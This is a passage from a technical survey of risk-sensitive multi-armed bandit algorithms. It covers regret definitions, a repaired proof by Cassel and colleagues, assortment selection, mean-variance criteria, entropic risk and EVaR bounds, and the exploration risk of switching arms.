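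Without smoothness, the expected score can differ from the true score by an amount of order $1/\sqrt T$, as it can for CVaR. Suppose an arm pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and the criterion is the average of the worst half of outcomes. The arm's true score is 0. The score computed from the rewards received is positive if slightly fewer than half of them are 0, but it is still 0 if slightly more than half are, so its expected value is about $0.4/\sqrt T$. Cassel and colleagues found gaps of this order when they simulated single arms with awkward distributions, and they prove the faster rate for CVaR only if the arms have positive density around the relevant percentile.

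These simulations show a limit of the proof more than of learning. With one arm, the learner and the oracle benefit equally from luck, so stream regret is zero. With several arms, stream regret could also be small if the learner pulls the same arm as the oracle in nearly all rounds.

### An error in the 2018 proof and its repair

For smooth criteria, Cassel and colleagues (2018) state that stream and proxy regret differ by at most order $K^2\log(KT)/T$ for every policy. Their proof treats $U$ as nearly linear around the expected mixture $\mathbb{E}[\bar F_T]$, which requires $\bar F_T$ to stay close to its expectation. To show this, they apply Hoeffding's inequality to the indicators of whether the learner pulls arm $i$ in each round, and conclude that the variance of the arm's share of pulls is at most $1/T$. However, the inequality requires independent variables, and pulls in different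 rounds are usually dependent. For example, if a learner tosses a fair coin once to choose between two arms and pulls the chosen arm in every round, each arm's share is either 0 or 1, and its variance is $1/4$ for every $T$.

The theorem itself is also false, and a slightly more elaborate policy gives a counterexample. The criterion is negative variance. Arm 1 gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and arm 2 always gives 1. The learner pulls arm 1 for the first half of the rounds. If its average reward is then below 0.5, the learner switches to arm 2 for the second half. Otherwise, the learner keeps pulling arm 1.

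Suppose the average over the first half is $0.5-e$ with $e>0$, so that the learner switches. The share of 1s in the full record is $0.75-e/2$, and the record's variance is

$$0.1875 + 0.25e - 0.25e^2,$$

while the variance of the true mixture is 0.1875. Switching after bad luck makes the two halves of the record differ by more than the arms' means do. When the learner stays with arm 1, no effect of order $e$ compensates for this. Since $e$ is typically of order $1/\sqrt T$, the record's expected variance exceeds the mixture's by about $0.07/\sqrt T$. The oracle always pulls arm 2 and scores exactly 0, so stream regret exceeds proxy regret by the same $0.07/\sqrt T$. For large $T$ this is more than any fixed multiple of $\log T/T$.

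The journal version replaces the theorem with a bound that depends on the policy. For any fixed mixture $F$ and large enough $T$,

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[U(\hat F_T)-U(\bar F_T)]\bigr| \le \beta J_T^2 + \beta J_T\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\bar F_T-F\rVert, \qquad J_T = 2K\sqrt{\frac{\log(KT)}{aT}}.$$

The right side is of order $\log T/T$ only if the learner's shares of pulls settle quickly. They don't in the example above, where the learner ends with either all or half of its pulls on arm 1. U-UCB satisfies this requirement because it gives inferior arms only about $\log T$ pulls, so $\bar F_T$ approaches $F_*$ at rate $\log T/T$.

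The proof also has to deal with the oracle, which might switch arms in response to luck. Cassel and colleagues assume that moving away from the best arm costs at least a fixed amount per unit of distance:

$$U(F)\le U(F_*)-\frac{1}{\eta}\lVert F-F_*\rVert.$$

The oracle can gain at most $\beta J_T$ per unit of distance by exploiting luck, and $J_T$ shrinks as $T$ grows. Beyond some horizon, the oracle loses more by switching than it can gain, apart from a term of order $\log T/T$. Every convex criterion satisfies the assumption if only one arm is best. The Sharpe and Sortino ratios satisfy it with a somewhat worse constant when the arms' means are at least the target.

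The repaired theorem gives U-UCB a stream regret of order $\log T/T$ for smooth criteria, as the 2018 paper stated. The weaker bound of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ never depended on the faulty step. The repair does not restore the claim that proxy and stream regret are nearly the same for every policy, so a proxy regret result for another algorithm doesn't carry over to stream regret without checking how that algorithm's pulls settle. The repaired bound also grows like $K^2\log K$ in the number of arms. Cassel and colleagues suspect the true growth is $K$ or $K\log K$ and leave lower bounds open.

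### Choosing assortments of products

U-UCB learns about every arm separately, which is impractical when the arms are combinations of a few ingredients. Xi and colleagues study an online shop that has $N$ products and can show each visitor at most $K$ of them. Each set of products, or assortment, is an arm. The shop knows the profit $r_i$ on each product but not how much customers like it. A visitor who sees the assortment $S$ buys product $i$ with probability

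$$\frac{v_i}{1+\sum_{j\in S}v_j}$$

and otherwise buys nothing. With 10 products and room for 4, the shop has 385 assortments to choose from but only 10 unknown preferences $v_i$.

Their algorithm shows the same assortment until a visitor leaves without buying. The expected number of sales of product $i$ in such an episode is $v_i$, so the average over episodes is an unbiased estimate of $v_i$. The algorithm then raises every estimate by a margin for uncertainty and shows the assortment that would have the highest score if the raised values were correct.

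Under a risk criterion, raising the preferences might not give an optimistic score, since more sales of one product could make an assortment's profits more erratic. If the criterion is quasiconvex, the score of the smallest of the best assortments can't fall. That assortment's true profit distribution is a mixture of its distribution under the raised preferences and its distributions after removing one product. Under a quasiconvex criterion, a mixture scores no higher than its highest-scoring component. Removing a product from the smallest best assortment makes it strictly worse, so the distribution under the raised preferences must score at least as high as the true one.

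The total per-arm regret is of order $\sqrt{NT}$ up to logarithms, compared with $\sqrt{\binom{N}{K}T}$ if the shop treats every assortment as a separate arm. Xi and colleagues also ran a simulation based on 1,728 cars, in which the shop had room for 100 and the criterion was CVaR over the worst 5% of profits. Algorithms that maximised expected profit stayed far below the best CVaR, while the risk-aware versions did much better.

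### What a sensitive criterion costs

The margins in both algorithms depend on how much the score can change when the estimates are slightly wrong. Xi and colleagues derive a constant for each criterion that bounds how much errors in the estimated customer preferences can change its value. The table gives these constants for rewards between 0 and 1, and the constant $b$ that Cassel and colleagues use in U-UCB. The numerical values are for $r=0.5$, $\rho=\theta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$.

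| Criterion | Constant for assortments | Value | $b$ in U-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Negative semi-variance | $2r^2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropic risk | $2e^{\theta}/\theta$ | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Negative variance | $6$ | 6 | 2.2 |
| Mean-variance | $2+6\rho$ | 8 | 4 |
| Sortino ratio | $2\varepsilon^{-1/2}+\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ | 1,020 | 625 |
| Sharpe ratio | $2\varepsilon^{-1/2}+3\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ | 3,020 | 12,000 |

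The two sets of constants measure responses to different errors, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. In both columns the ratios are far more sensitive than the other criteria, because their denominators can be as small as $\sqrt\varepsilon$. A tiny error in the estimated variance or semi-variance then changes the ratio a great deal.

In the assortment problem, the leading term of the regret bound is proportional to the constant, whereas in U-UCB the bound on pulls grows with $b^2$. With $a=\tfrac12$, $c=3$ and a million rounds, the bound for the Sortino ratio is about $518{,}000{,}000/\Delta^2$ pulls of an inferior arm. If two arms have Sortino ratios that differ by 1, U-UCB would give the worse arm about 47% of the million pulls even with perfect estimates of both ratios, because the bonuses are much larger than the gap. The regret is logarithmic in the long run, but a million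 rounds is far too few for that to show. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by 100 would multiply $b$ by 1,000 and the bound on pulls by a million.

These constants cover the worst distribution between 0 and 1, which for the Sortino ratio has no shortfalls. The ratio of an arm that regularly falls short is much less sensitive, so a policy that adapted its bonus to each arm could explore far less.

The constant for entropic risk is much larger than necessary when $\theta$ is small. At $\theta=0.01$ the formula gives 202, although the criterion is then almost the same as the mean. When Xi and colleagues bound the change in the average of $e^{-\theta x}$, they treat $e^{-\theta x}$ as if it could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For rewards between 0 and 1 it is at least $e^{-\theta}$, and also using this lower bound at that step reduces the constant to $2(e^\theta-1)/\theta$, which approaches 2 as $\theta$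 shrinks. The growth for large $\theta$ comes from the criterion itself, because a slight rise in the probability of paying 0 can then sharply lower the value of an arm that nearly always pays 1.

### Which functions of the mean and variance are learnable

Zimin and colleagues study criteria that depend only on an arm's mean and variance. These include negative variance, mean-variance and the Sharpe ratio, but not semi-variance, entropic risk or the Sortino ratio. They prove that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, a learner can achieve logarithmic per-arm regret for every continuous function of the mean and variance. The function doesn't have to be quasiconvex, because per-arm regret compares only single arms, not mixtures of them.

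Their algorithm, φ-LCB, uses a function $\varphi$ that limits how much the score can change when the mean and variance together change by a given amount. They minimise losses, so their lower confidence bound corresponds to an upper one here. The bonus after $n$ pulls is $\varphi$ applied to an error of order $\sqrt{\log T/n}$, and with high probability the number of pulls of an inferior arm is at most

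$$\frac{36\ln T}{\bigl(\varphi^{-1}(\Delta_i/2)\bigr)^2}+1.$$

The growth in $T$ is always logarithmic, but the dependence on the gap can be very different:

- If the score changes at most in proportion to the error, as for mean-variance with $\rho\le1$, the bound is about $144\ln T/\Delta_i^2$ pulls.
- For the mean minus the standard deviation, it is about $576\ln T/\Delta_i^4$. The square root of the variance is infinitely steep at zero, and halving the gap multiplies the bound by 16 instead of 4.
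- For the function $-1/\ln(x/2)$ of the mean $x$, set to 0 at $x=0$, it is about $9e^{4/\Delta_i}\ln T$. With a gap of 0.1 this is more than $10^{18}$ pulls.

The bound for the standard deviation is probably too pessimistic, because the square root is steepest near zero, where the variance is easiest to estimate. For example, an arm that pays 1 with a small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a variance close to $p$. After $n$ pulls, the estimate of that variance is typically off by about $\sqrt{p/n}$, so the estimated standard deviation is off by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, whatever $p$ is.

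Optimism can fail completely when the criterion is discontinuous. Zimin and colleagues give an example in which a bad arm lies exactly at an isolated point of low value. Their second arm has a variance of 0.75, which is impossible because rewards between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, but the example is easy to repair. Let the score be 0 if the mean is exactly 0.5 and the variance exactly 0.1, ½ if the variance is at least 0.2, and 1 otherwise. Arm 1 has mean 0.5, variance 0.1 and a continuous distribution, so its true score is 0. Arm 2 gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its score is ½. The estimates for arm 1 approach the bad point but almost never equal it, so an optimistic learner keeps giving the arm a score of 1 and pulling it.

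Under a more realistic discontinuous criterion, the best arm is the one with the highest mean among those whose variance is below a threshold. Learning is possible here if no arm's variance is exactly at the threshold. The algorithm φ-LCB2 first pulls each arm until its estimates are clearly on one side of the threshold, and then proceeds as before. This first phase takes up to $324\ln T/e_i^2$ pulls of arm $i$, where $e_i$ is the distance from the arm to the threshold. For an arm whose variance is within 0.01 of the threshold, this limit is over three million times $\ln T$, even if the arm is plainly inferior.

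### Kernel bandits

In some problems the learner chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as doses or prices, and can't try them all. A kernel is a function that specifies how similar the mean rewards of two actions are likely to be, so a reward from one dose also gives information about nearby doses. Dey and colleagues extended risk-sensitive learning to this setting for cumulative prospect theory. They cite earlier work from 2022 that did the same for mean-variance and CVaR.

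They couldn't use Cassel and colleagues' theory directly, because prospect theory can magnify small probabilities so strongly that the score satisfies no continuity condition of the kind the theory requires. Instead they assume that each reward is the action's mean plus noise, and that the learner knows the noise distribution for every action. Changing the mean then shifts the reward distribution without changing its shape. They prove that such a shift changes the score by at most twice its size, whatever the probability weights, so a confidence interval for the mean gives a confidence interval for the score.

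Dey and colleagues' strongest bound on total per-arm regret is of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ up to logarithms, where $\gamma_T$ measures how much $T$ rewards can reveal about the unknown function. They note that this is the same rate as for the mean. The algorithm that achieves this bound works in phases and eliminates clearly inferior actions. In simulations with 49 actions, a simpler upper confidence bound algorithm with a weaker guarantee had lower regret at every horizon they tried, up to 64,000 rounds.

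Much of this result comes from assuming that the noise distribution is known. Given an action's noise distribution, the learner only has to estimate the action's mean. For entropic risk and mean-variance, the score is then the unknown mean plus a known number. Dey and colleagues also analyse a version that learns the noise distribution from the rewards, which adds regret. In four of their five test problems, its regret was about 20 to 26 times that of the known-noise version. In the fifth, where some actions had a small chance of a very large gain, it was almost 2,000 times as high.

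## Learning with semi-variance and entropic risk

Semi-variance depends on the average of squared shortfalls, and entropic risk depends on the average of exponentials. A learner can therefore transform each reward as it arrives and run a standard algorithm for average rewards. This fully solves the problem for semi-variance. It also finds the best arm for entropic risk, but the number of pulls required can grow exponentially with $\theta$.

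### Semi-variance becomes an ordinary bandit

The learner replaces each reward $x$ with

$$y = -\max(r-x,\,0)^2.$$

The mean of the transformed reward $y$ is the arm's negative semi-variance, so the best arm is the one with the highest mean $y$. Cassel and colleagues point out that every linear criterion reduces to an average in this way. The three definitions of regret coincide for a linear criterion, so a regret guarantee for average rewards also applies to it.

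The algorithm's assumptions now have to hold for $y$ instead of $x$. If no reward can fall below some level $m$, then $y$ lies between $-(r-m)^2$ and 0, and UCB1 works after rescaling. For unbounded rewards, Cassel and colleagues require the squared shortfall to be sub-Gaussian, which is much stricter than requiring sub-Gaussian rewards. The probability of a reward below $-x$ has to shrink roughly like $e^{-cx^4}$ for some constant $c>0$. Normally distributed rewards don't meet this condition, so the learner needs a larger bonus for arms with few pulls.

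The choice of algorithm matters a lot when shortfalls are rare. With $r=0.5$, arm C's transformed reward is −6.25 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, while arms A and B always give 0. After rescaling to $[0,1]$, C's gap is 0.1, and the UCB1 bound allows about 11,000 pulls of C in a million rounds. UCB1 explores more than it needs to here because its bonus must be large enough for the most variable rewards possible in that range.

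KL-UCB, analysed by Maillard, Munos, Stoltz and their coauthors, adapts to the data. Its index is the highest mean consistent with the arm's record, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An arm keeps the highest possible index until its first shortfall, after which its index stays below that maximum. If the best arm never falls short, KL-UCB therefore never pulls C again after C's first shortfall, which takes 10 pulls on average. If the best arm sometimes falls short too, the reduction in pulls is smaller but still large. To tell a 10% chance of the same shortfall from a 5% chance, KL-UCB needs about 670 pulls in a million rounds, while the UCB1 bound is about 44,000.

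The transformation turns every reward above the target into 0, so no algorithm can tell from the transformed rewards whether a reward cleared the target narrowly or easily. Suppose two arms have normal rewards with mean 3 and standard deviations 1 and 1.2, and the target is 0. The second arm's semi-variance is more than eight times the first's, but shortfalls are so rare that after 100 pulls of each arm there is a 47% chance that all 200 transformed rewards are 0. Someone who knew that the rewards were normal could use the original rewards from the same pulls to estimate each standard deviation to within about 7%, and would usually see which arm was safer. An algorithm that uses the transformed rewards doesn't need to know the form of the distribution, but it learns about shortfalls only when they occur.

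### The logarithm changes the cost of a mistake

For entropic risk, the transformed reward is $-e^{-\theta x}$. Its mean is $-w$, where $w=\mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta X}]$, and the arm with the smallest $w$ has the highest entropic risk. An average-reward algorithm will therefore find the right arm, but the regret it minimises is measured in $w$. In entropic risk, the gap of arm $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{\theta}\log\frac{w_i}{w_*},$$

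where $w_*$ belongs to the best arm. This gap depends on the ratio of the two averages, not their difference. At $\theta=1$, averages of 0.51 and 0.50 correspond to a gap of 0.02, while averages of 0.02 and 0.01 correspond to a gap of 0.69. An average-reward algorithm treats the two differences as equal.

The logarithm also makes the definition of regret important. If a small share $f$ of the pulls goes to arm $i$, the per-arm regret is $f\Delta_i$, but the proxy regret is about

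$$\frac{f}{\theta}\left(\frac{w_i}{w_*}-1\right) = \frac{f}{\theta}\left(e^{\theta\Delta_i}-1\right).$$

Suppose B is the best arm and the learner occasionally pulls C. At $\theta=1$, each pull of C adds 0.95 to the total per-arm regret and 1.59 to the total proxy regret. At $\theta=3$, the figures are 2.27 and about 300, provided the learner pulls C in far fewer than one round in 900. A strongly risk-averse person who is affected by the whole record of rewards therefore loses far more from a little exploration than the per-arm regret shows.

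Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, prove that both quantities converge to the best arm's value under the same policy, at similar rates apart from constants. They mainly study planning, where each arm is a possible next move whose estimated value drifts as the search explores later moves, so they replace the usual bonus of order $\sqrt{\log t/s}$ after $s$ pulls with one of order $\sqrt{\sqrt t/s}$. With costs between $-R$ and $R$, the average entropic risk approaches its optimum at rate $e^{2\theta R}/\sqrt n$ after $n$ rounds, where the exponent is $\theta$ times the width of the cost range.

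### Rare losses and large θ

The exponential in that rate comes from rare losses. Arm C pays −2 with probability 0.1 and 2 otherwise, so the loss accounts for a share

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{2\theta}}{0.1\,e^{2\theta}+0.9\,e^{-2\theta}} = \frac{1}{1+9e^{-4\theta}}$$

of the average $w$. The table shows how this share grows, and how many pulls bring the typical error in C's estimated entropic risk down to 0.1. The last column keeps C's two payments but changes the probability of the loss until it supplies exactly half of $w$.

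| $\theta$ | Share due to C's loss | Pulls for an error of 0.1 | Loss that would supply half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 200 | 1 in 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 550 | 1 in 8 |
| 1 | 86% | 640 | 1 in 56 |
| 2 | 99.7% | 220 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 100 | 1 in 163,000 |

The number of pulls for arm C peaks near $\theta=0.8$ and then falls. Once the loss accounts for nearly all of $w$, entropic risk is about $-2+\log(10)/\theta$. The learner then only has to estimate the frequency of the loss, and dividing by $\theta$ shrinks the effect of any error in that estimate. A large $\theta$ is therefore not a problem if every loss that matters is reasonably common.

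Entropic risk gets harder to estimate as $\theta$ grows, because rarer losses affect it. At $\theta=3$, a loss that occurs once in 163,000 pulls lowers an arm's entropic risk from 2 to 1.77. After 10,000 pulls, there is a 94% chance that the loss hasn't appeared and the estimate is still exactly 2. The probability of a loss that accounts for half of $w$ shrinks like $e^{-\theta R}$, where $R$ is now the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, so the number of pulls before it first appears grows like $e^{\theta R}$.

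Cassel and colleagues require $e^{-\theta X}$ to be sub-Gaussian, which in practice means that rewards must be bounded below. This rules out many familiar distributions, including the normal. If $X$ is normal, $e^{-\theta X}$ is lognormal, and its tail is too heavy to be sub-Gaussian. Ang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming normal rewards and estimating the mean and variance instead.

### How large the bonus has to be

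An optimistic learner uses the highest plausible entropic risk, which corresponds to the lowest plausible $w$. It must therefore subtract the bonus from the estimated average before taking the logarithm, as Fei and colleagues (2020) explain in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. They also keep the reduced average from falling below the value of $w$ for an arm that always gives the maximum reward.

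For rewards between 0 and $R$, $e^{-\theta x}$ lies between $e^{-\theta R}$ and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error in $w$ after $n$ pulls is of order $(1-e^{-\theta R})/\sqrt n$. The slope of $\frac1\theta\log w$ is at most $e^{\theta R}/\theta$, so the error in entropic risk can be as large as

$$\frac{e^{\theta R}-1}{\theta}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

When $R=1$, the factor in front is 1.7 for $\theta=1$ and about 2,200 for $\theta=10$. The number of pulls grows with the square of this factor, so this argument gives a bound of order $e^{2\theta R}$.

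Xu, Gao and He (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, arrive at the same factor from a different direction. They consider someone who will receive an uncertain income $X$ and can spend an amount $\lambda$ of it in advance. The optimized certainty equivalent is the value of the best choice,

$$\max_{\lambda}\bigl\{\lambda+\mathbb{E}[u(X-\lambda)]\bigr\}.$$

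With $u(x)=(1-e^{-\theta x})/\theta$ this is entropic risk. Xu and colleagues use a bonus proportional to $|u(-R)|=(e^{\theta R}-1)/\theta$, where $R$ is the largest possible loss. The bonus grows with $\theta$, so a more risk-averse learner explores more. This is reasonable because such a learner stands to lose more from an undetected rare loss. They leave open whether a smaller bonus would be enough.

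### Maillard's RA-UCB

*Robust Risk-Averse Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Maillard, 2013) introduced RA-UCB, the first bandit algorithm for this kind of criterion. Its regret bound holds with high probability, whereas most other results bound expected regret, which Maillard considers less informative. A policy with a regret of 10 in every trial has the same expected regret as one with no regret in 99 trials out of 100 and a regret of 1,000 in the other. Someone who wants to avoid rare, large losses in the rewards has good reason to want to avoid rare, large regret too.

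Descriptions of RA-UCB differ. Maillard refers to a coherent risk measure, but Cassel and colleagues describe the criterion as entropic risk, which isn't coherent. They also group RA-UCB with algorithms that compare arms' distributions, whereas *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, which Maillard coauthored, lists it among those that score the whole record of rewards. RA-UCB's bound therefore can't be compared directly with a bound on per-arm regret.

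### Why no algorithm avoids the exponential

Fei and colleagues proved that exponential growth is unavoidable. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a learner takes $H$ actions in a row, each paying between 0 and 1, and entropic risk applies to the total for the episode. A bandit with rewards between 0 and $H$ is a special case, and they used one for the proof. For large enough $K$ and $H$, every algorithm has a total regret over $K$ episodes of at least order

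$$\frac{e^{\theta H/2}-1}{\theta}\sqrt{T\log T}, \qquad T=KH.$$

Entropic risk always lies between the lowest and highest possible rewards, so regret can't exceed $H$ per episode, however large $\theta$ is. Fei and colleagues use this fact to show that the exponential in the lower bound isn't just an effect of scale. The lower bound is compatible with the cap of $H$ per episode because it applies only when $K$ is large. For smaller $K$, the learner may lose a fixed amount in every episode because it hasn't yet seen the events that distinguish one arm from another.

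A bandit with rewards of 0 or $R$ shows how this happens. Let an inferior arm pay 0 with probability $p=e^{-\theta R}$, and let the best arm pay 0 half as often. Their values of $w$ are about $2p$ and $1.5p$, so the gap in entropic risk is $\log(4/3)/\theta$, or $0.29/\theta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two arms is only about $0.19p$. By Lai and Robbins's bound, a good policy must pull the inferior arm at least about

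$$5.2\,e^{\theta R}\log T$$

times in the long run. With $\theta R=10$ this is 114,000 times $\log T$, which is more than a million pulls when $T$ is a million. A learner who cared only about the mean could ignore the difference, since the two arms' means differ by about 0.00002 of the range.

A smaller gap between the arms explains the exponent $\theta H/2$ in the regret bound. If the two arms differ in entropic risk by only $\epsilon$, telling them apart takes on the order of $e^{\theta R}/(\theta\epsilon)^2$ pulls. For a given $T$, the hardest gap is the one that takes about $T$ pulls to detect, so $\epsilon$ is of order $e^{\theta R/2}/(\theta\sqrt T)$. Losing $\epsilon$ in each of $T$ rounds gives a regret of order $e^{\theta R/2}\sqrt T/\theta$.

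The first upper bounds were much larger than this. Fei and colleagues' algorithms had regret bounds with an exponent proportional to $\theta H^2$, because errors compounded from one step of the episode to the next. *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduced the exponent to $\theta H$ by working with $e^{-\theta V}$ instead of $V$, where $V$ is the entropic risk of the remaining rewards. Errors don't compound this way in bandits because each pull has only one step. In *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Jin and Lavaei (2022) found exponential factors in both the upper and lower bounds when the environment changes over time.

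### Risk-seeking and risk-averse learners

Many of these papers write the criterion as $\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta X}]$, so $\beta=-\theta$. The criterion is risk-averse when $\beta$ is negative and risk-seeking when $\beta$ is positive, since rare large gains dominate the exponential average when $\beta$ is positive. Replacing each reward $x$ with $R-x$ turns rare losses into rare gains, but it also turns the best arm into the worst. The risk-averse learner's target, the arm with the fewest rare large losses, becomes the arm with the fewest rare large gains, while a risk-seeking learner looks for the arm with the most. A lower bound for one problem therefore doesn't automatically give a lower bound for the other.

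Fei and colleagues stated their bound for both positive and negative $\beta$, but the proof needed correcting. Liang and Luo (2022) corrected it in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* and proved a tighter bound, but only for positive $\beta$, the risk-seeking case. The tighter bound approaches the known one for average rewards as $\beta$ shrinks to zero.

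*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) bounds the number of episodes a learner needs to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$, for both signs of $\beta$. Earlier lower bounds for this kind of problem grew like $e^{|\beta|H}$ and upper bounds like $e^{2|\beta|H}$.

Their hard problem is a bandit in disguise. The learner waits in a starting state for as long as it likes, walks down a branching tree to one of many endpoints, and takes a final action there. It then lands in a good state that pays 1 in every remaining step or a bad state that pays nothing. One combination of waiting time, endpoint and action has a slightly better chance of reaching the good state, and each combination acts as an arm. For a risk-averse learner, Essakine and Vernade make failure rare, with a probability of about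 $e^{-|\beta|H}$. For a risk-seeking learner they make success equally rare. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of episodes needed for small $\epsilon$ is at least of order

$$\frac{SAH}{(\beta\epsilon)^2}\,e^{|\beta|G}\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

where $G$ is the largest total reward that an episode can produce. $G$ is at most $H$, and much less if only a few steps can pay anything.

Their algorithm matches this bound up to logarithms and a factor of $e^{2\max\{0,\beta\}}$. For a risk-averse learner the factor is 1, so the algorithm's exponent matches the bound's. For a risk-seeking learner the factor is $e^{2\beta}$, which doesn't grow with the episode length.

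The improvement comes from a more careful estimate of the error in the exponential average. Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the range of $e^{-\theta X}$, not its variance. If $X$ is never negative, $e^{-\theta X}$ is at most 1, so its variance is at most its mean $w$. The expected squared relative error after $n$ pulls is then at most $1/(nw)$. Since $w$ is at least $e^{-\theta R}$, about $e^{\theta R}/(\theta\epsilon)^2$ pulls are enough. With $\theta R=10$, replacing $e^{2\theta R}$ with $e^{\theta R}$ divides the bound by about 22,000.

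The same idea works for regret in an ordinary bandit. KL-UCB takes the small variance into account automatically. Run on the transformed rewards $-e^{-\theta x}$, shifted to lie between 0 and 1, it pulls an inferior arm at most about

$$\frac{2e^{\theta R}}{(\theta\Delta_i)^2}\log T$$

times for large $T$, which has the same exponent as the lower bound. For reinforcement learning, Essakine and Vernade's result concerns identification and doesn't settle regret. The general regret bounds they list still grow like $e^{|\beta|H}$, against $e^{|\beta|H/2}$ in Fei and colleagues' lower bound.

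### Entropic value-at-risk

The parameter $\theta$ is hard to choose, partly because it depends on the unit of reward. Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) replaces it with a tail fraction $\alpha$, as in CVaR, and chooses $\theta$ by optimisation. With higher values better, it is

$$\text{EVaR}_\alpha(F)=\sup_{\theta>0}\left\{-\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta X}]-\frac1\theta\log\frac1\alpha\right\}.$$

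For each $\theta$, the expression in braces is entropic risk minus a constant. EVaR is therefore convex over mixtures, like CVaR, so playing a single arm is best. EVaR is also coherent, because the best $\theta$ adjusts when the unit of reward changes.

*EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (Ahmadipour and Garivier, 2025) explains how EVaR differs from entropic risk by imagining an opponent who can alter the reward probabilities. Under entropic risk, the opponent is penalised $1/\theta$ for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered distribution and the true one. At $\theta=1$, the opponent raises the probability of arm C's loss from 10% to 86%, which is the loss's share of the exponential average. Under EVaR there is no penalty, but the divergence can be at most $\log(1/\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.2$, the opponent can raise the probability of C's loss to 86.5%, so C's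 EVaR is −1.46. Under CVaR, the opponent cannot multiply any probability by more than $1/\alpha$. The loss can become at most five times as likely, so C's CVaR is 0. EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same $\alpha$, so a guarantee for EVaR also holds for CVaR.

A fixed transformation of the rewards no longer works, because the best $\theta$ differs between arms. With $\alpha=0.2$, the best $\theta$ for C is about 1.01, while B has no finite best $\theta$. B's lowest reward, 1, has a probability above $\alpha$, so the expression keeps rising toward 1 as $\theta$ increases.

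Ahmadipour and Garivier ask how many pulls a learner needs to name the arm with the best EVaR, with an error probability of at most $\delta$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and poor rewards during the search don't count against the learner. Their algorithm follows a method called Track-and-Stop:

1. Treat each arm's empirical distribution as its true one, and find the share of pulls for each arm that would most quickly rule out every rival explanation in which another arm is best.
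2. Pull the arms so that their shares approach these proportions.
3. Stop when the evidence against every rival explanation passes a threshold that depends on $\delta$.

As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, the expected number of pulls matches the lower bound, which is proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$. The hard part is computing how far an arm's distribution would have to move to change the ranking. EVaR is convex over mixtures, so the distributions at or below any level form a convex set, and finding the nearest distribution with a lower EVaR is a convex problem. The distributions at or above a level generally don't form a convex set, so finding the nearest one with a higher EVaR is harder. For some simple families, such as rewards of 0 or 1, the arm with the best EVaR is also the one with the highest mean, so neither computation is necessary.

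The result doesn't bound regret, and U-UCB's theory doesn't cover EVaR for all rewards between 0 and 1, because EVaR is too sensitive to very rare losses. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 0 with probability one in a million, and 1 otherwise. At $\alpha=0.05$ its CVaR is 0.99998, but its EVaR is 0.74. If the probability of a 0 is one in a trillion, EVaR is still only 0.88. In a million pulls of this second arm, a learner will almost certainly get only rewards of 1, and so will estimate its EVaR as 1.

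## Learning with mean-variance: the cost of switching arms

With semi-variance and entropic risk, a learner can transform each reward as it arrives and then work with averages. This doesn't work for mean-variance, because the variance depends on each reward's distance from the average of all the rewards received, and that average depends on which arms the learner pulls. Trying another arm can therefore lower the score if the arm has a lower mean-variance than the best one. If its mean is different, switching also adds to the variance of the rewards, even when both arms have the same mean-variance.

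### The two parts of the regret

Suppose arm $i$ has supplied a share $f_i$ of the rewards, with average $m_i$ and variance $v_i$, and let $m$ be the average of the whole record. By the formula for the variance of a mixture, the record's mean-variance is

$$\sum_i f_i\,(m_i-\rho v_i)\;-\;\rho\sum_i f_i\,(m_i-m)^2.$$

Sani and colleagues compare this score with the mean-variance of $T$ rewards from the best arm. They pair each pull of an inferior arm with a reward that the best arm would have given instead, which turns the first sum into a sum of gaps. Apart from chance errors in the averages and variances, the regret per round is

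$$\sum_i f_i\,\Delta_i+\rho\sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\,(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2.$$

The first sum is the per-arm regret. Sani and colleagues call the second part exploration risk. In their version of the formula, this second part is four times as large because two of their inequalities each double it, but the extra factor doesn't affect the rates.

Let $\Gamma_i=\mu_i-\mu_*$ be the difference between the means of arm $i$ and the best arm. If the learner pulls the best arm nearly all the time, each pull of arm $i$ adds about $\Delta_i+\rho\,\Gamma_i^2$ to the total regret. Of the three arms used earlier, A is best at $\rho=1$. C has a higher mean-variance than B, but an occasional pull of C adds 1.22 to the regret and one of B adds 1.18, because C's mean is further from A's.

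Exploration risk does not depend on the number of switches. A learner who pulls one arm for the first half of the rounds and another for the second half has the same exploration risk as one who alternates every round. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) studies a different problem, in which every switch carries a penalty, and obtains a total regret of order $(T/\log T)^{2/3}$.

### A loss without an inferior arm

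When the objective is negative variance, an arm whose reward is always 0 and an arm whose reward is always 1 tie for best. But splitting the pulls equally between them gives a variance of 1/4, a loss due entirely to exploration risk.

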